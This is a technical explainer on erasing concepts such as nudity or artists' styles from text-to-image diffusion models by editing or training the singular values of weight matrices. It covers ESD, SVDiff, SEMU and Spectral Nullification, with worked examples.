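# Erasing concepts from diffusion models by editing singular values

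## Diffusion models, singular values and the task of erasing a concept

Concept erasure means changing a generative model, or the way it runs, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. The concept can be an object, an artist's style, a person, or a kind of content such as nudity. Most of the research concerns text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written prompt into a picture, especially Stable Diffusion, whose code and weights are public. Some erasure methods retrain large parts of the model. Others change only the singular values of certain weight matrices. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its input along particular directions.

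### From noise to image

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Training adds Gaussian noise of known strength to an image and teaches a neural network to predict that noise. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest models that work on raw pixels takes 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor, and they moved the process into a compressed space instead. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore images, first turns the image into a smaller array called the latent. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a latent of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, which is one forty-eighth as many numbers.

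Write z₀ for the clean latent and ε for the noise. The noisy latent at step t is

zₜ = aₜ z₀ + bₜ ε

where aₜ shrinks and bₜ grows as t increases. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, c)‖² small. Here ε_θ is the network's prediction and c stands for the encoded prompt. (The network also receives t, which the notation leaves out.)

A separate network, the text encoder, encodes the prompt. Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 1* model card describes it as a fixed, pretrained CLIP encoder. CLIP is a model that scores how well images and texts match. The text encoder produces one vector, or embedding, for each token (a word or a piece of one).

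Generation starts from a latent of pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current latent, and a sampling rule uses the prediction to estimate the clean latent and produce a slightly less noisy version of the current one. After the last step, often the thirtieth or fiftieth, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into a picture.

One more device strengthens the influence of the prompt, and erasure methods rely on it heavily. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, drop the prompt from a random fraction of the training examples and put an empty one, ∅, in its place, so that a single network learns to denoise both with text and without it. When sampling, they run the network both ways and combine the two predictions:

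ε̃ = ε_θ(zₜ, ∅) + s [ε_θ(zₜ, c) − ε_θ(zₜ, ∅)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, and the guidance scale s multiplies it. At s = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1 it goes further in the prompt's direction. (Ho and Salimans use a weight w with s = 1 + w.) A larger s improves image quality but reduces variety. A typical setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5, so guidance magnifies the prompt's contribution several times at every step.

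### Inside a cross-attention layer

The denoising network in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, which passes the image through coarser and then finer resolutions. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes how cross-attention layers at several of these resolutions let each location in the image use the relevant parts of the prompt.

Take one such layer. Let xₙ be the vector of image features at position n, and cₗ the embedding of the prompt's l-th token. The layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and each have matrices of their own. In head h, the matrix W_Q turns the image features into a query qₙ = W_Q xₙ, and W_K turns each token's embedding into a key kₗ = W_K cₗ. The attention weight of token l at position n is

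Aₙₗ = exp(qₙ·kₗ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qₙ·kₘ / √d)

with d the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum running over all tokens m. The weights at one position are positive and add up to 1. Two further matrices decide what arrives there: W_V turns the token's embedding into a value, and W_O carries the value back into the space of image features. Multiplied together they form the OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V. The layer as a whole then adds to the image features at position n the vector

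Δxₙ = Σₕ Σₗ Aₙₗ⁽ʰ⁾ W_OV⁽ʰ⁾ cₗ

Suppose the prompt is "a church on a hill" and one head, at a position near the top of the picture, puts a weight of 0.7 on "church". The head then adds 0.7 times W_OV c_church at that position, plus similar terms with smaller weights for the other tokens. The OV matrix determines which visual features a word contributes, and the attention weights determine where and how strongly the head adds them.

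This split comes from research on language models. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021, on the research site Transformer Circuits Thread, that attention heads add their outputs independently and that the choice of token can be separated algebraically from what a head takes from it and passes on. *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Bae, Jo and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to image generation. The split is useful for erasure because one can analyse the OV matrices once, before generating anything. They stay the same at every denoising step, while the attention weights change with the image features.

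The separation has limits. Keys and values come from the same text embeddings, so the content of the prompt also affects where the heads attend. Editing an OV matrix also changes the image features that later layers receive, and therefore their queries. But the edit does not change the attention weights in its own layer.

Ziv and Sharif (2026) point out in *Haste Makes Waste?* that most erasure methods were designed for early Stable Diffusion models with a U-Net, whereas newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a transformer backbone without these separate cross-attention layers. The newer models also predict a velocity, the direction from noise towards image, instead of the noise. Results from the older design therefore may not carry over to them.

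### What a singular value does

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The input directions vᵢ are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and so do the output directions uᵢ. The singular values σᵢ are non-negative numbers, by convention in descending order. Applied to a vector c, the matrix gives

W c = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢᵀc) uᵢ

so each piece, or spectral component, measures how far c extends along vᵢ, multiplies the result by σᵢ, and outputs that amount of uᵢ. For an OV matrix, vᵢ is a direction in the space of text embeddings and uᵢ a direction in the space of image features. Bae and colleagues write embeddings as rows rather than columns, as do Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Steps Matter*, which is why u stands for the text side and v for the image side in both papers.

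As a small example, let W be the matrix with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3). The squares of its singular values are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, whose rows are (52, 36) and (36, 73). The eigenvalues add up to 125 and multiply to 2,500, so they are 100 and 25, and the singular values are σ₁ = 10 and σ₂ = 5. Solving for the eigenvectors gives the input directions v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6). Dividing W vᵢ by σᵢ gives the output directions u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1).

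The input c = (2, 1) extends 2 units along v₁ (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) and 1 unit along v₂ (0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1). The output is 10 × 2 units of u₁ plus 5 × 1 unit of u₂, or (20, 5), and multiplying W by c directly gives the same answer. Lowering σ₁ from 10 to 4 changes the output to (8, 5). Lowering it to 0 removes the first component and leaves the second unchanged, giving (0, 5). In general, adding δᵢ to the singular value σᵢ adds δᵢ (vᵢᵀc) uᵢ to the output.

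The same arithmetic shows where side effects come from. With σ₁ set to zero, the input (4, −3) still gives (0, 25), because it is perpendicular to v₁. The input (1, 0) used to give (6, 4) but now gives (0, 4), because part of it lies along v₁. If c stood for the concept to remove and (1, 0) for a harmless one, the edit would have damaged the harmless one in proportion to how far it extends along v₁. The decomposition depends on the matrix alone, not on any concept, so there is no guarantee that "Van Gogh" will line up with a handful of input directions. Researchers have to examine trained models to find out whether concepts do line up that way.

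### Two aims, and why filters fell short

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, define the goal by its output: given a prompt that includes the unwanted concept, the model must not return an image typical of it. On its own, a model that answered every prompt with grey fog would meet that definition. Hence the second demand, which *Precise, Fast, and Low-Cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* states alongside the first: the erasure should have minimal impact on everything else. The two pull against each other most where concepts resemble one another. Upman et al. (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, note that an intervention can be too coarse to tell a target concept from neighbours that share its visual structure. (How researchers score either aim is a subject of its own.)

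Simpler remedies existed before anyone edited weights. The first public release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that censored images it classed as unsafe. But the code was also public, and a tutorial soon offered to show users how to remove the filter in five seconds. Safe Latent Diffusion steers the sampling process away from unsafe content, but whoever runs the code can leave that step out too. This is much less of a problem when a company keeps the model on its own servers, where users can't change the code.

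Filtering explicit images out of the training data only partly stops a model from producing them. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this and trained on the remaining data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, then ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests. An automatic nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a drop of about half. Users also complained that image quality had suffered. Retraining is also a poor way to handle complaints that come in after release, since each artist who objected to imitation would require another run.

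### The Erased Stable Diffusion loss

Gandikota and colleagues proposed to adjust the finished model instead, with a method they named Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It needs no images, only a short text such as "Van Gogh" or "nudity". They start from the distribution they would like the edited model to have:

P_new(z) ∝ P(z) / P(c|z)^η

P(z) is the original model's distribution over images, P(c|z) is the probability that image z shows concept c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The more recognisable the concept in an image, the less likely that image becomes. Bayes' rule replaces P(c|z) with P(z|c)P(c)/P(z), and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

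∇log P_new(z) = ∇log P(z) − η [∇log P(z|c) − ∇log P(z)]

A diffusion model's noise prediction approximates such a gradient up to a negative factor, so each gradient can give way to a prediction. Writing ε₀ for the frozen original model and ε_θ for the copy under training, the loss is

L = ‖ ε_θ(zₜ, c) − [ ε₀(zₜ, ∅) − η (ε₀(zₜ, c) − ε₀(zₜ, ∅)) ] ‖²

The first term is the edited model's prediction when the prompt names the concept, and the expression in square brackets is its training target. The target is the original model's prediction for an empty prompt, ε₀(zₜ, ∅), minus η times the change in that prediction when the prompt names the concept. If the original model predicts 0.2 for some entry of the latent without a prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh", then at η = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. With η = 0 the model would learn to ignore the concept's name, while a positive η trains it to move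 its prediction away from the concept.

Guidance then enlarges the effect. If the edited model fits its target perfectly and its prediction for the empty prompt hasn't changed, sampling at guidance scale s pushes the image away from the concept with strength sη, whereas the original model pushes towards it with strength s. At η = 1, the two pushes are equal in size and opposite in direction.

This training takes much less compute than retraining the model from scratch. At each step, the current copy generates a partly denoised latent from the concept's name, the frozen original makes its two predictions on that latent, and an update moves the copy towards the target. Erasing a concept takes a thousand steps, with one example per step.

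This loss includes only the target concept, so it doesn't penalise damage to other concepts. They have to be protected through the strength η and the choice of which weights to train. Gandikota and colleagues tried two sets of weights. ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers and mostly acts when the prompt names the concept, which suits erasing a particular artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers, which help to draw a car even when the word "car" isn't in the prompt. They used ESD-u to erase nudity, since many prompts that lead to nude images never mention it.

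ESD-u reduced the 796 flagged images to 134, far fewer than remained after retraining. At η = 1, the edit removed 83% of nudity cases but also cut a classifier's accuracy on images of ordinary objects by 7%; at η = 10, it removed 92% but cut accuracy by 34%. Erasing whole classes of object was even less precise. Across ten classes, the classifier's recognition of the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, but recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Recognition of "church" remained at 54.2% after erasure because the edit tended to remove the crosses but leave the building.

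The paper also claims that users cannot circumvent the erasure even if they have access to the weights. This claim was too strong, because Bandara and colleagues list four later attack methods that exposed weaknesses in erased models.

Ziv and Sharif call the ESD loss a central building block of many later methods of this type, and they write it with velocities instead of noise predictions for newer models. A common variant, which Kim and Qi give as the general form, replaces the reversed target with the original model's prediction on a replacement prompt, so that the model learns to treat "Van Gogh" like "artist". Ziv and Sharif also found that the ESD loss works badly on models that have been further trained to generate an image in one to four steps. That training builds the effect of guidance into the weights and distorts the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt,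 which the target depends on. The loss does not restrict which weights θ contains, so θ can be as small as a list of singular values.

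## Training only the singular values

Researchers first trained singular values alone to add concepts to image generators. *SVDiff* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to generate a new subject, such as one particular dog, from three to five photographs. DreamBooth, a widely used method for this, retrains all the model's weights, and a full checkpoint takes up 3.66 GB. With so many free weights and so few photographs, the model can also overfit, reproducing the photographs and losing some of its general ability. *SVDiff* freezes the singular vectors and trains only the singular values, which cuts the file to 1.7 MB.

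The idea of training only the singular values comes from FSGAN, a method for generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN is an older type of image generator with two networks, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. To adapt a GAN to a new kind of image, FSGAN decomposes the weights of both networks and trains only their singular values, using the ordinary GAN objective and a few examples.

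### How SVDiff works

The method first computes the singular value decomposition of every weight matrix in the model. It does this once, and the result can be stored on disk.

The weights of a convolution layer form a four-dimensional array (output channels × input channels × height × width), which must be turned into a matrix before it can be decomposed. SVDiff follows FSGAN in flattening the last three dimensions into one. A kernel with 320 output channels, 320 input channels and a 3 by 3 window becomes a matrix with 320 rows and 2,880 columns. Flattening the kernel does not change what the layer computes. At each position, the convolution takes the patch of features under its window, written as a column of 2,880 numbers, and multiplies it by this matrix. An input direction vᵢ is then a small pattern across a patch, and an output direction uᵢ is a mixture of output channels. Biases and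 other one-dimensional weights have no such decomposition, so Han and colleagues train them directly.

Next, each singular value σᵢ receives a spectral shift δᵢ, which starts at zero. The model rebuilds its weights as

W_δ = U diag(ReLU(σ + δ)) Vᵀ

where the columns of U and V are the output and input directions, and diag places the numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that no singular value becomes negative. A shift of −4 turns a singular value of 10 into 6, and a shift of −12 turns it into 0.

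Training then adjusts δ and keeps U, V and σ fixed. To add a subject, Han and colleagues use the normal denoising loss on the new photographs plus a weighted prior-preservation loss. This second term is the same denoising loss on images that the original model generated, and it helps preserve what the model could already generate. After training, only δ and any one-dimensional weights that changed need to be saved. The rebuilt matrix is the same size as the old one, so generating an image takes no longer than before.

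### Results on adding subjects

Han and colleagues judged that, after 500 or 1,000 training steps, SVDiff's pictures of single subjects were similar to DreamBooth's. For images with two subjects, they had raters on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform compare 400 pairs, with ten raters per pair. The raters preferred SVDiff to full fine-tuning 60.9% of the time. Both models were trained on composite images with the two subjects side by side, so the difference comes from which parameters were updated.

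Their experiments on editing a single image are more relevant to side effects. They trained the model on one picture and its caption, then changed the caption to request an edit. After full fine-tuning, the model sometimes failed to remove an object or change a dog's pose because it had overfitted to the picture. With spectral shifts, it made these edits but sometimes changed the background too.

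Two of their smaller experiments are also useful for erasure. In the first, multiplying all the shifts by a common factor after training strengthened or weakened the learned attributes, so one can adjust a finished edit without retraining. At a factor of 2, the images departed from the prompt and came out dark. In the second, they limited the rank of the shifts. With rank 1, the model could still reproduce the subject from the training prompt, but it reproduced details less well when the prompt changed.

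### Replacing the loss

The formula for W_δ is the same whether training adds a concept or removes one. To build an eraser, one can replace the denoising loss with the Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) loss and train the shifts δ instead of the weights θ. Each training step otherwise runs as in ESD. The frozen original model is the same network with δ = 0 (and the original one-dimensional weights), so training doesn't require a second full copy in memory. The saved shifts are an eraser module that removes the concept when applied, and setting them to zero restores the original model.

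A counterpart to the prior-preservation loss can be added to the ESD loss as the term λ‖ε_δ(zₜ, c′) − ε₀(zₜ, c′)‖², where ε_δ is the prediction of the model with shifts δ, ε₀ is the original model's prediction, and c′ is drawn from prompts for retained concepts. This term penalises any change in the model's predictions for those prompts.

This method is constructed here from two published parts. A search of arXiv and the web, using terms such as "singular value fine-tuning" and "spectral shift" together with "concept erasure" and "unlearning", found no published eraser that trains only the singular values of the model's weights, so there are no figures for how thoroughly it would erase a concept or what damage it would do. Some published methods sound similar but involve no training. The Spectral Eraser, the central component of *CURE* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025), computes a projection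 from a formula. Bandara and colleagues scale the spectral components of OV matrices.

Anyone building such an eraser would have to choose which matrices to include. In Han and colleagues' work, the shifts for all cross-attention layers take up 194 KB, and those for the key and value matrices alone take up 84.8 KB, or roughly 21,000 numbers at four bytes each. When they added subjects to the model, training all the cross-attention layers preserved the subject's identity better than training only the keys and values, and training all the two-dimensional weights in the U-Net did better still. These findings may not carry over to erasure. For erasing an artist's style, the cross-attention layers are the obvious place to start, as in ESD-x.

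SVDiff also decomposes each stored matrix separately. Stable Diffusion stores the value matrices of all the heads in a layer as one stacked matrix, so a single spectral component can contribute to every head's values. The stacked matrix's singular values differ from those of any one head's OV matrix.

### The gradient for one singular value

The effect of an erasing loss on the shifts follows from the chain rule. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, so that the entry G_ab is the rate at which the loss rises as W_ab increases. As long as σᵢ + δᵢ is positive, raising δᵢ changes W_ab at the rate (uᵢ)ₐ(vᵢ)_b, the product of one entry from each singular vector. Summing over all entries gives

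∂L/∂δᵢ = Σₐ Σ_b G_ab (uᵢ)ₐ (vᵢ)_b = uᵢᵀ G vᵢ

The gradient through the ReLU is zero when σᵢ + δᵢ is negative, so a component that training has pushed below zero gets no gradient that could bring it back.

To see what the formula means, take a single token embedding c with output y = Wc, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Then G = g cᵀ, and

uᵢᵀ G vᵢ = (uᵢᵀg)(vᵢᵀc)

The factor vᵢᵀc measures how far the embedding extends along the input direction vᵢ. The factor uᵢᵀg is the rate at which the loss rises as the output moves along uᵢ. A singular value gets a large gradient only if both factors are large, so the prompt must activate the component and the component's output must affect the loss. With many tokens and training examples, the gradient is the sum of these products, and those with opposite signs cancel.

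The matrix from the previous section, with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3), has singular values 10 and 5. The input c = (2, 1) extends 2 units along v₁ and 1 unit along v₂. If g = (3, −1), the gradients for the two singular values are 3 × 2 = 6 and −1 × 1 = −1. A step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the first singular value to 9.4 and raises the second to 5.1. An erasing loss can therefore strengthen some components while weakening others, which zeroing components cannot do.

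The example also shows how much of the gradient is lost. G has the rows (6, 3) and (−2, −1), so its squared entries add up to 50. The two gradients just computed account for 6² + 1² = 37 of that. The other 13 comes from changes that would connect v₁ to u₂ and v₂ to u₁. Full fine-tuning can make these changes, but training only the singular values cannot, because the pairs of directions are fixed.

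With the ESD loss, the first gradient has a simple source. Before any training, the edited model's prediction equals the original's, and the difference between that prediction and its training target reduces to

(1 + η) [ε₀(zₜ, c) − ε₀(zₜ, ∅)]

which is 1 + η times the change that the concept's name makes to the prediction. Gandikota and colleagues amplified this change tenfold and passed it through the decoder to make it visible, and the resulting images showed the styles and attributes of the concepts. The first update therefore goes to components that carry some of this difference from the text to the image. It doesn't follow that they carry nothing else. A component that "Van Gogh" shares with "oil painting" gets the same gradient whether or not its loss would ruin other oil paintings, unless the loss includes a retention term.

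### Counting the parameters

In a cross-attention layer, a matrix that projects text embeddings of 768 numbers to vectors of 320 has 320 × 768 = 245,760 weights but only 320 singular values.

The usual small alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and inserts smaller trainable matrices into the model's layers (*UnHype*, 2026). For a matrix W with M rows and N columns, LoRA learns an M × r matrix B and an r × N matrix A and uses W + BA, where the rank r is a small number that the user chooses. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so LoRA trains 320 + 768 = 1,088 numbers for this projection. At rank 8 it trains 8,704.

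| What training changes | Numbers trained for a 320 × 768 matrix |
|---|---|
| All weights | 245,760 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 8,704 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 1,088 |
| Singular values | 320 |

A rank-1 LoRA changes W along a single pair of input and output directions, which can be any directions. Spectral shifts can change the strength of all 320 pairs already in the matrix, but they can't create a new one. An eraser made of shifts is also unusually compact to distribute, since anyone with the original weights can recompute the directions.

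Training so few parameters requires a larger learning rate. Han and colleagues used about 10⁻³, roughly a thousand times the rate for full fine-tuning. Part of the reason may be that changing fewer parameters moves the matrix less at each step. Optimisers such as Adam change each trained parameter by approximately the learning rate at every step, so changing all 245,760 weights moves the matrix about 28 (√768) times as far as changing its 320 singular values. This would explain only a small part of the thousandfold difference.

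### A ceiling of 0.2 million

Unlike LoRA, whose size is adjustable, SVDiff can train only as many singular values as the model has. *Source-Prior-Driven Selective Adaptation for Efficient Diffusion Model Finetuning* (Xiong, Cheng and Fu, 2026) puts the maximum at about 0.2 million trainable parameters on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training more would require adding other kinds of parameters. The storage figures from Han and colleagues fit this estimate. Shifts for the whole U-Net take up 1,404 KB, of which 430 KB is one-dimensional weights. The remaining 970 KB or so holds about 240,000 numbers at four bytes each.

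Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned the model on three visual styles. They measured adaptation by comparing its output with images in the new style, using the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), and retention by computing the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for its output on ordinary prompts. Both are distances between sets of images in a feature space, and lower is better. The table also includes DoRA, a variant of LoRA that separates the size of an update from its direction, and Xiong and colleagues' own method, Linear-Only. Linear-Only trains individual weights whose removal does little harm to the original model's output.

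| Method | Trained parameters | WikiArt: KID × 1,000 / FID | Anime: KID × 1,000 / FID | Cyberpunk: KID × 1,000 / FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVDiff | 0.2 million | 40.70 / 18.83 | 34.50 / 21.20 | 8.40 / 20.94 |
| LoRA | 1.6 million | 47.62 / 18.71 | 63.44 / 19.94 | 10.98 / 20.97 |
| DoRA | 1.6 million | 46.33 / 18.85 | 36.59 / 19.61 | 11.22 / 21.53 |
| Linear-Only | 21.4 million | 17.15 / 18.52 | 22.28 / 33.11 | 7.39 / 26.17 |

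SVDiff adapted to all three styles better than LoRA and DoRA did, with about an eighth of their parameters. Its retention was about the same as theirs on WikiArt and Cyberpunk and slightly worse on Anime. As Xiong and colleagues emphasise, their own method adapts much better at 21.4 million parameters, most clearly on WikiArt. However, on Anime and Cyberpunk it also damaged ordinary images considerably more than SVDiff did.

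The comparison is weakened by the SVDiff results coming from a separate table that doesn't specify how many images were used for each score, since FID depends heavily on that number. Xiong and colleagues used either 1,000 or 50,000 ordinary images, and the smaller sample gave FIDs above 50 for LoRA and DoRA. SVDiff's scores of around 20 therefore suggest the larger sample, which would make the rows comparable.

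The retention scores are encouraging for erasure, but they come from models that learned a style rather than removed one. An erasing loss might change the singular values more than learning a style did. If the 0.2 million parameters were too few to erase a concept completely, there would be no rank to increase to add more.

### The closest published erasers

The nearest relative is a method by Sendera, Struski and colleagues (2025), in *SEMU*. It also trains a small matrix between frozen singular vectors, but the vectors come from the gradient of a forgetting loss instead of the weights. For each layer, SEMU computes this gradient G on examples of what the model should forget, decomposes it, and keeps the first r pairs of directions. It chooses the smallest r for which the squared singular values kept make up at least a share γ of the total. The layer's weights then become

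W + U_r R V_rᵀ

with R, an r × r matrix that starts at zero, as the only part that training changes. At r = 18, for instance, R has 324 entries, about as many as the 320 singular values of the projection above.

SEMU's directions fit the task from the start. In the two-by-two example, G is the product of one column and one row, so a single pair of directions captures all 50 units of its squared size, while the directions for both singular values of W together capture 37. However, SEMU's directions differ for every concept, so distributing the edit separately from the model would also require storing them, which takes 18 × 1,088 = 19,584 numbers in this case. Spectral shifts for different concepts all use the same directions, which makes them easy to add together but also lets them interfere.

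Sendera and colleagues designed the method to work without a dataset of what the model should retain, and they report that it is competitive with existing methods on image classification and generation. They contrast it with SalUn, an earlier unlearning method that selects weights by the size of their gradients and modifies half of them.

*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also decomposes the gradient, but at every training step. It discards the weak components and uses the rest to update the full weight matrix. The gradient is a sum, G = G_f + G_r, of one part that promotes forgetting and one that protects everything else. If both parts are substantial along a direction but their sum is small, they nearly cancel, so a small step in that direction improves one objective and worsens the other. On a diffusion model trained on classes of images, the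 paper reports complete removal of the target class and a 23.6% improvement in image quality for the retained classes. The gain in image classification was smaller. After forgetting a random tenth of its training data, the model differed from one retrained without that data by an average of 1.10 points, compared with 1.21 for SalUn.

The same conflict can arise when training singular values. The gradient for δᵢ is the sum of two scalars, uᵢᵀG_f vᵢ and uᵢᵀG_r vᵢ. If they have opposite signs, any small change to that singular value helps one objective and harms the other. A singular value can only increase or decrease, whereas full fine-tuning may be able to move the weights in a different direction that improves both objectives.

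Other erasure methods use LoRA to keep the parameter count low. UnHype cites MACE (2024) as evidence that LoRA can remove concepts as well as add them. HyperErase (2026) is a closer precedent for combining the ESD loss with few parameters. It collects LoRA checkpoints from ESD-u training on many concepts, then trains a second network to produce a suitable LoRA for each prompt. SPARE (Mola and Pereira, 2026) uses gradients to locate the parameters most responsible for a concept, then restricts the update to sparse low-rank adapters. These methods show that erasure doesn't require retraining most of the weights. But LoRA learns its own directions, so their success is little evidence about whether fixed directions would be enough.

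*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) also gives some evidence against relying on strength alone. In its test on the concept "cat", multiplying all the weights in the key and value matrices by 0.5 made almost no difference to the generated cats, while a small rotation of each layer's weights clearly changed the images. The paper concludes that concepts depend more on the directions of the weight vectors than on their size.

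Multiplying a matrix by 0.5 halves all its singular values, so this experiment rules out erasing a concept by reducing them all in proportion. It doesn't rule out unequal changes, because these also change the direction of the output. In the two-by-two example, halving both singular values turns the output (20, 5) into (10, 2.5), which has the same direction, but lowering only the first from 10 to 4 gives (8, 5), which has a different one. A trained eraser would have to change the singular values by different proportions, and it would work best if the target concept and the retained ones already used different components.

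## Finding and zeroing the components that carry a concept

Spectral Nullification, an erasure method from Bae and colleagues, looks for the spectral components that carry individual concepts in Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers and sets them to zero. It needs no training. It ranks the components of all the OV matrices by how differently they respond to a prompt with the concept and one without it, then scales down the top-ranked components.

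### The procedure

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of every head's OV matrix.
2. Write two prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". Run both through the text encoder and average the token embeddings of each, which gives two vectors, c̄_base and c̄_concept.
3. Give component i of head h the score aᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ = σᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ (vᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ᵀ c̄_concept − vᵢ⁽ʰ⁾ᵀ c̄_base), its singular value times the change in projection.
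4. Rank the components of all heads in a single list by |aᵢ⁽ʰ⁾| and take the top k per cent. This set is the concept's spectral signature.
5. Replace each head's OV matrix with

W̃_OV = W_OV + (α − 1) Σ_{i∈S} σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

where S contains the signature's components in that head. Setting α to 0 removes them, 1 leaves the model as it was, and values above 1 strengthen them. Erasure normally uses α = 0 at every denoising step, though a later variant changes α from step to step.

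Each output direction has length 1, so |aᵢ| is how much the component's output differs between the two averaged embeddings. The square root of the sum of aᵢ² over one head gives a score for the whole head. Bae and colleagues rank components across the entire model because a head with a low score can still contain a component that responds strongly.

The two-by-two matrix from the previous sections, with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3), can stand in for one head. Let the averaged embedding be (2, 1) without the concept and (3, 0.5) with it. The projection onto v₁ rises from 2 to 2.2, and the projection onto v₂ from 1 to 2.1. Multiplying these increases by the singular values 10 and 5 gives scores of 2 and 5.5, so the second component ranks higher despite its smaller singular value. Zeroing it changes the output for the concept prompt from (22, 10.5) to (22, 0), and for the base prompt from (20, 5)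 to (20, 0).

The edit has removed most of the difference between the prompts, but it has also removed something from the base prompt. The score depends only on the change in projection, whereas the edit removes the whole projection. A component whose projection rises from 100 to 101.1 gets the same score as one that rises from 0 to 1.1, but zeroing the first would do far more damage to ordinary pictures. The score also doesn't account for retained concepts, so they are protected only by keeping k small.

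The procedure takes little compute. Bae, Jo and colleagues report on their project page that Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 195 cross-attention heads with 64 components each, or 12,480 in total. The decomposition with four prompt pairs takes 33 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. The cached result occupies 2.17 GB, but the signature is only a list of component numbers.

### Folding the edit into the output matrix

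Although the formula changes the OV matrix, the model never stores that matrix. It stores W_O and W_V separately. The edit can still go into the stored weights, because the output directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Multiplying W_OV from the left by uᵢᵀ therefore leaves only the i-th term:

uᵢᵀ W_OV = σᵢ vᵢᵀ, and so uᵢ uᵢᵀ W_OV = σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Let P be the sum of uᵢuᵢᵀ over the signature's components in this head. Substituting into the edit formula gives

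W̃_OV = [I + (α − 1)P] W_OV = [I + (α − 1)P] W_O W_V

Replacing W_O with [I + (α − 1)P] W_O and leaving W_V alone therefore gives the same edit. In the example, u₂ = (0, 1), so P has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). At α = 0 the edited matrix has the rows (6, 8) and (0, 0), which turns (3, 0.5) into (22, 0), as before. A layer's stored output matrix consists of its heads' W_O matrices side by side, so each head's block gets its own correction. The file stays the same size and generation takes no longer.

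One can also multiply each head's output by the bracket while the model runs, which makes it easy to change α or switch the edit off. Storing the edit in the weights leaves no separate step for a user to delete, and at α = 0 the edited weights no longer contain the removed components. Anyone with a copy of the original weights can still go back to them. Bandara and colleagues class Spectral Nullification as an inference-time method, which describes how researchers have run it, but one can also store the edit in the weights.

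P acts on a single head, so another head in the same layer can still write along the same direction uᵢ if the signature missed that head's components.

### Heads and components

Earlier work looked for concepts in whole attention heads. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) generated 2,100 random images and counted how often each visual concept drew the strongest attention from each head. Attention maps show where a head places a word's contribution, but not what that contribution is.

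Bae and colleagues also started with heads. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, they took the 20 heads with the highest scores for "Vincent van Gogh" and multiplied their outputs by α, which weakened or strengthened the style. They compared this with scaling the top 10% of components from anywhere in the model. The two edits are nearly the same size, with 1,280 components in the 20 heads and 1,248 in the top 10%. Scaling whole heads also changed unrelated parts of the picture, while scaling the selected components mostly confined the change to the concept.

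The paper's explanation is polysemanticity, which means that one unit in a neural network helps represent several unrelated things. A head that responds to Van Gogh also helps represent other things, and some of its 64 components do so without responding to Van Gogh. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison consists of example pictures, with no measure of how much else changed.

Components that matter for a concept can have small singular values. Bae and colleagues picked heads that respond strongly to Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso and plotted the score of every component in them. High scores appeared across the full range of singular values, and each painter had a different pattern within the same head. Because the score includes the singular value as a factor, a component with a small one scores high only if the concept changes its projection a great deal. Removing the components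 with the largest singular values, or keeping only those as in data compression, would therefore miss much of what distinguishes one painter from another.

### What the signatures contain

Bae and colleagues found that removing the top 15 to 20% of components eliminated the concept from the generated images. Removing more than 30% could lower the quality of the whole image. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, this means that erasing one concept takes deleting about 1,900 to 2,500 components, and that quality could drop somewhere above 3,700. In the larger model SDXL, which has 83,200 components, they found that concepts were spread more widely and that erasing one took removing 20 to 30% of components. The top of that range is about where image quality began to drop in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

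The paper describes these subspaces as low-dimensional, but a fifth of all the text-to-image components is a lot for one concept. If every signature took 20%, at most five concepts could have signatures that share no components.

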